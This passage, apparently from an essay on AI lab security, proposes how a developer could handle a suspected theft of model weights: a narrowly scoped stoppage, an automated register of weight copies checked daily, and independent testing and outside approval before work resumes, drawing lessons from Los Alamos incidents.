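The stoppage should cover only the systems an intruder could have reached by the suspected route. Los Alamos suspended chemistry and environmental research partly because of a laser accident and a false entry on a list of disks. An AI developer could start with one model and the sites that hold it, and widen the stoppage only if investigators find that the intruder went further. It should also decide beforehand which work must continue, such as monitoring for attacks, so that managers don't have to invent exceptions during an emergency.

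All of this depends on a reliable inventory. The investigation of the Los Alamos disks took about six months, partly because it is hard to prove that a recorded item never existed. A company's storage systems could automatically register every copy of the weights, along with its location, its creator and a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Software could compare the register with the actual storage every day. A second team should check the software, since a faulty program, like a dishonest employee, could falsely report a copy as missing. The register would cover only authorised storage, so the company would also need records of network traffic to look for copies that had been moved elsewhere.

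Finally, the company needs a test for when work can restart. Completing a training course is a poor test, because it shows only that people have heard the rules. Engineers should be able to explain how the weights got out or why the alarm was false. Testers who did not build the repair should also try the same route and fail. Someone outside the team that wants to resume should approve the restart, as the NNSA's local manager did for the riskier work at Los Alamos. An AI developer could give that job to the board committee that oversees security. The testers should return unannounced a few months later, because the 2006 breach happened 17 months after Los Alamos had formally finished restarting.
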